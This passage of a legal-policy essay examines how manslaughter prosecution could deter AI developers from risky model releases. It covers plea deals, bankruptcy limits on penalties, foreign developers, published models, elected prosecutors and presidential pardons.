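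An AI developer facing a manslaughter charge would probably want a similar deal, and a prosecutor unsure of proving causation might be glad to offer one. The deal could require outside testing, which might do more for safety than a conviction. But the public would learn less about what happened, no court would decide how homicide law applies to AI, and other developers might conclude that they could pay to avoid conviction. English prosecutors could not offer such a deal, because they can use deferred prosecution agreements only for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery.

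### Disasters, foreign rivals and published models

Penalties can't deter a company from causing a catastrophe that would leave no court to impose them. The threat of prosecution also weakens for disasters well short of that. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in one of two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, and the other has a 1 percent chance of causing five trillion. If the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, it has no financial reason to choose the safer way, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

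The threat of prison can help deter an executive because she can still be imprisoned after her company goes bankrupt. But it may not deter her if she doubts the disaster will happen, or expects a rival to cause it if she holds back. Ramakrishnan points out that a company already facing ruinous claims may take bigger risks to try to earn its way out, and a pending manslaughter charge could have the same effect.

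Delay weakens the threat as well. Prosecutors may take up to ten years from the Grenfell Tower fire to decide on charges. An AI executive weighing a release that will earn money this quarter may give little weight to a trial in the 2030s.

Foreign competition also limits what the threat can achieve. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a Chinese developer's executives could ignore an American indictment as long as they avoided countries that might extradite them. If American companies became more cautious and their users moved to a Chinese chatbot, some of the deaths would still happen. The threat would work better against a foreign company with offices or paying customers in the United States, because prosecutors could pursue its assets.

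Hosted chatbots keep logs, but if a developer publishes its model for anyone to download and an attacker runs a copy, nobody may be able to show which model he used. Suppose the company in the earlier example published its model, and this doubled the yearly chance of a fatal failure to 12 percent but cut the chance of conviction after a failure from 40 percent to 5 percent. The expected penalty would fall from $120 million to $30 million, so the company would benefit from the more dangerous choice. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule offsets some of this incentive, since a jury could find the choice to publish careless. A recklessness rule does the same, but only if prosecutors can first link the model to a death.

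### Prosecutors and politics

American prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to charge, and most chief local prosecutors and state attorneys general are elected. A charge against a famous AI company would attract attention whether or not it succeeded. Florida's attorney general, for example, was running for election while he investigated OpenAI. That doesn't make the investigation improper, and voters may reasonably want officials who take on powerful companies. But discretion and elections make the chance of prosecution depend on things other than how dangerous a model is.

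The defence in the worked example improves deterrence only if companies trust it. If they thought an unfriendly prosecutor could get round it, the expected penalty for a company that tested would return to $120 million, and the company would again do better not to test. It would also spend some of its money on lobbyists and campaign donations instead of safety.

A company can challenge a politically motivated charge, but it will rarely win. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who alleged racial bias could not obtain the prosecutors' files without some evidence that the government had not prosecuted similar people of other races. A developer claiming selective prosecution would probably have to identify a similar company that was not charged over a similar death, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare it with.

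Spreading the power to prosecute among fifty states gives some protection against officials going easy on companies they favour. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that, in damages suits, many courts in different states are harder for an industry to influence than one federal agency. The same reasoning applies to prosecutors.

Presidents can also pardon federal convictions. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, about two months after a judge had fined it $100 million for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. This was apparently the first presidential pardon of a corporation. A president cannot pardon a state manslaughter conviction, so a developer that expected a federal pardon would still have to worry about local prosecutors in places like Denver or Seattle.
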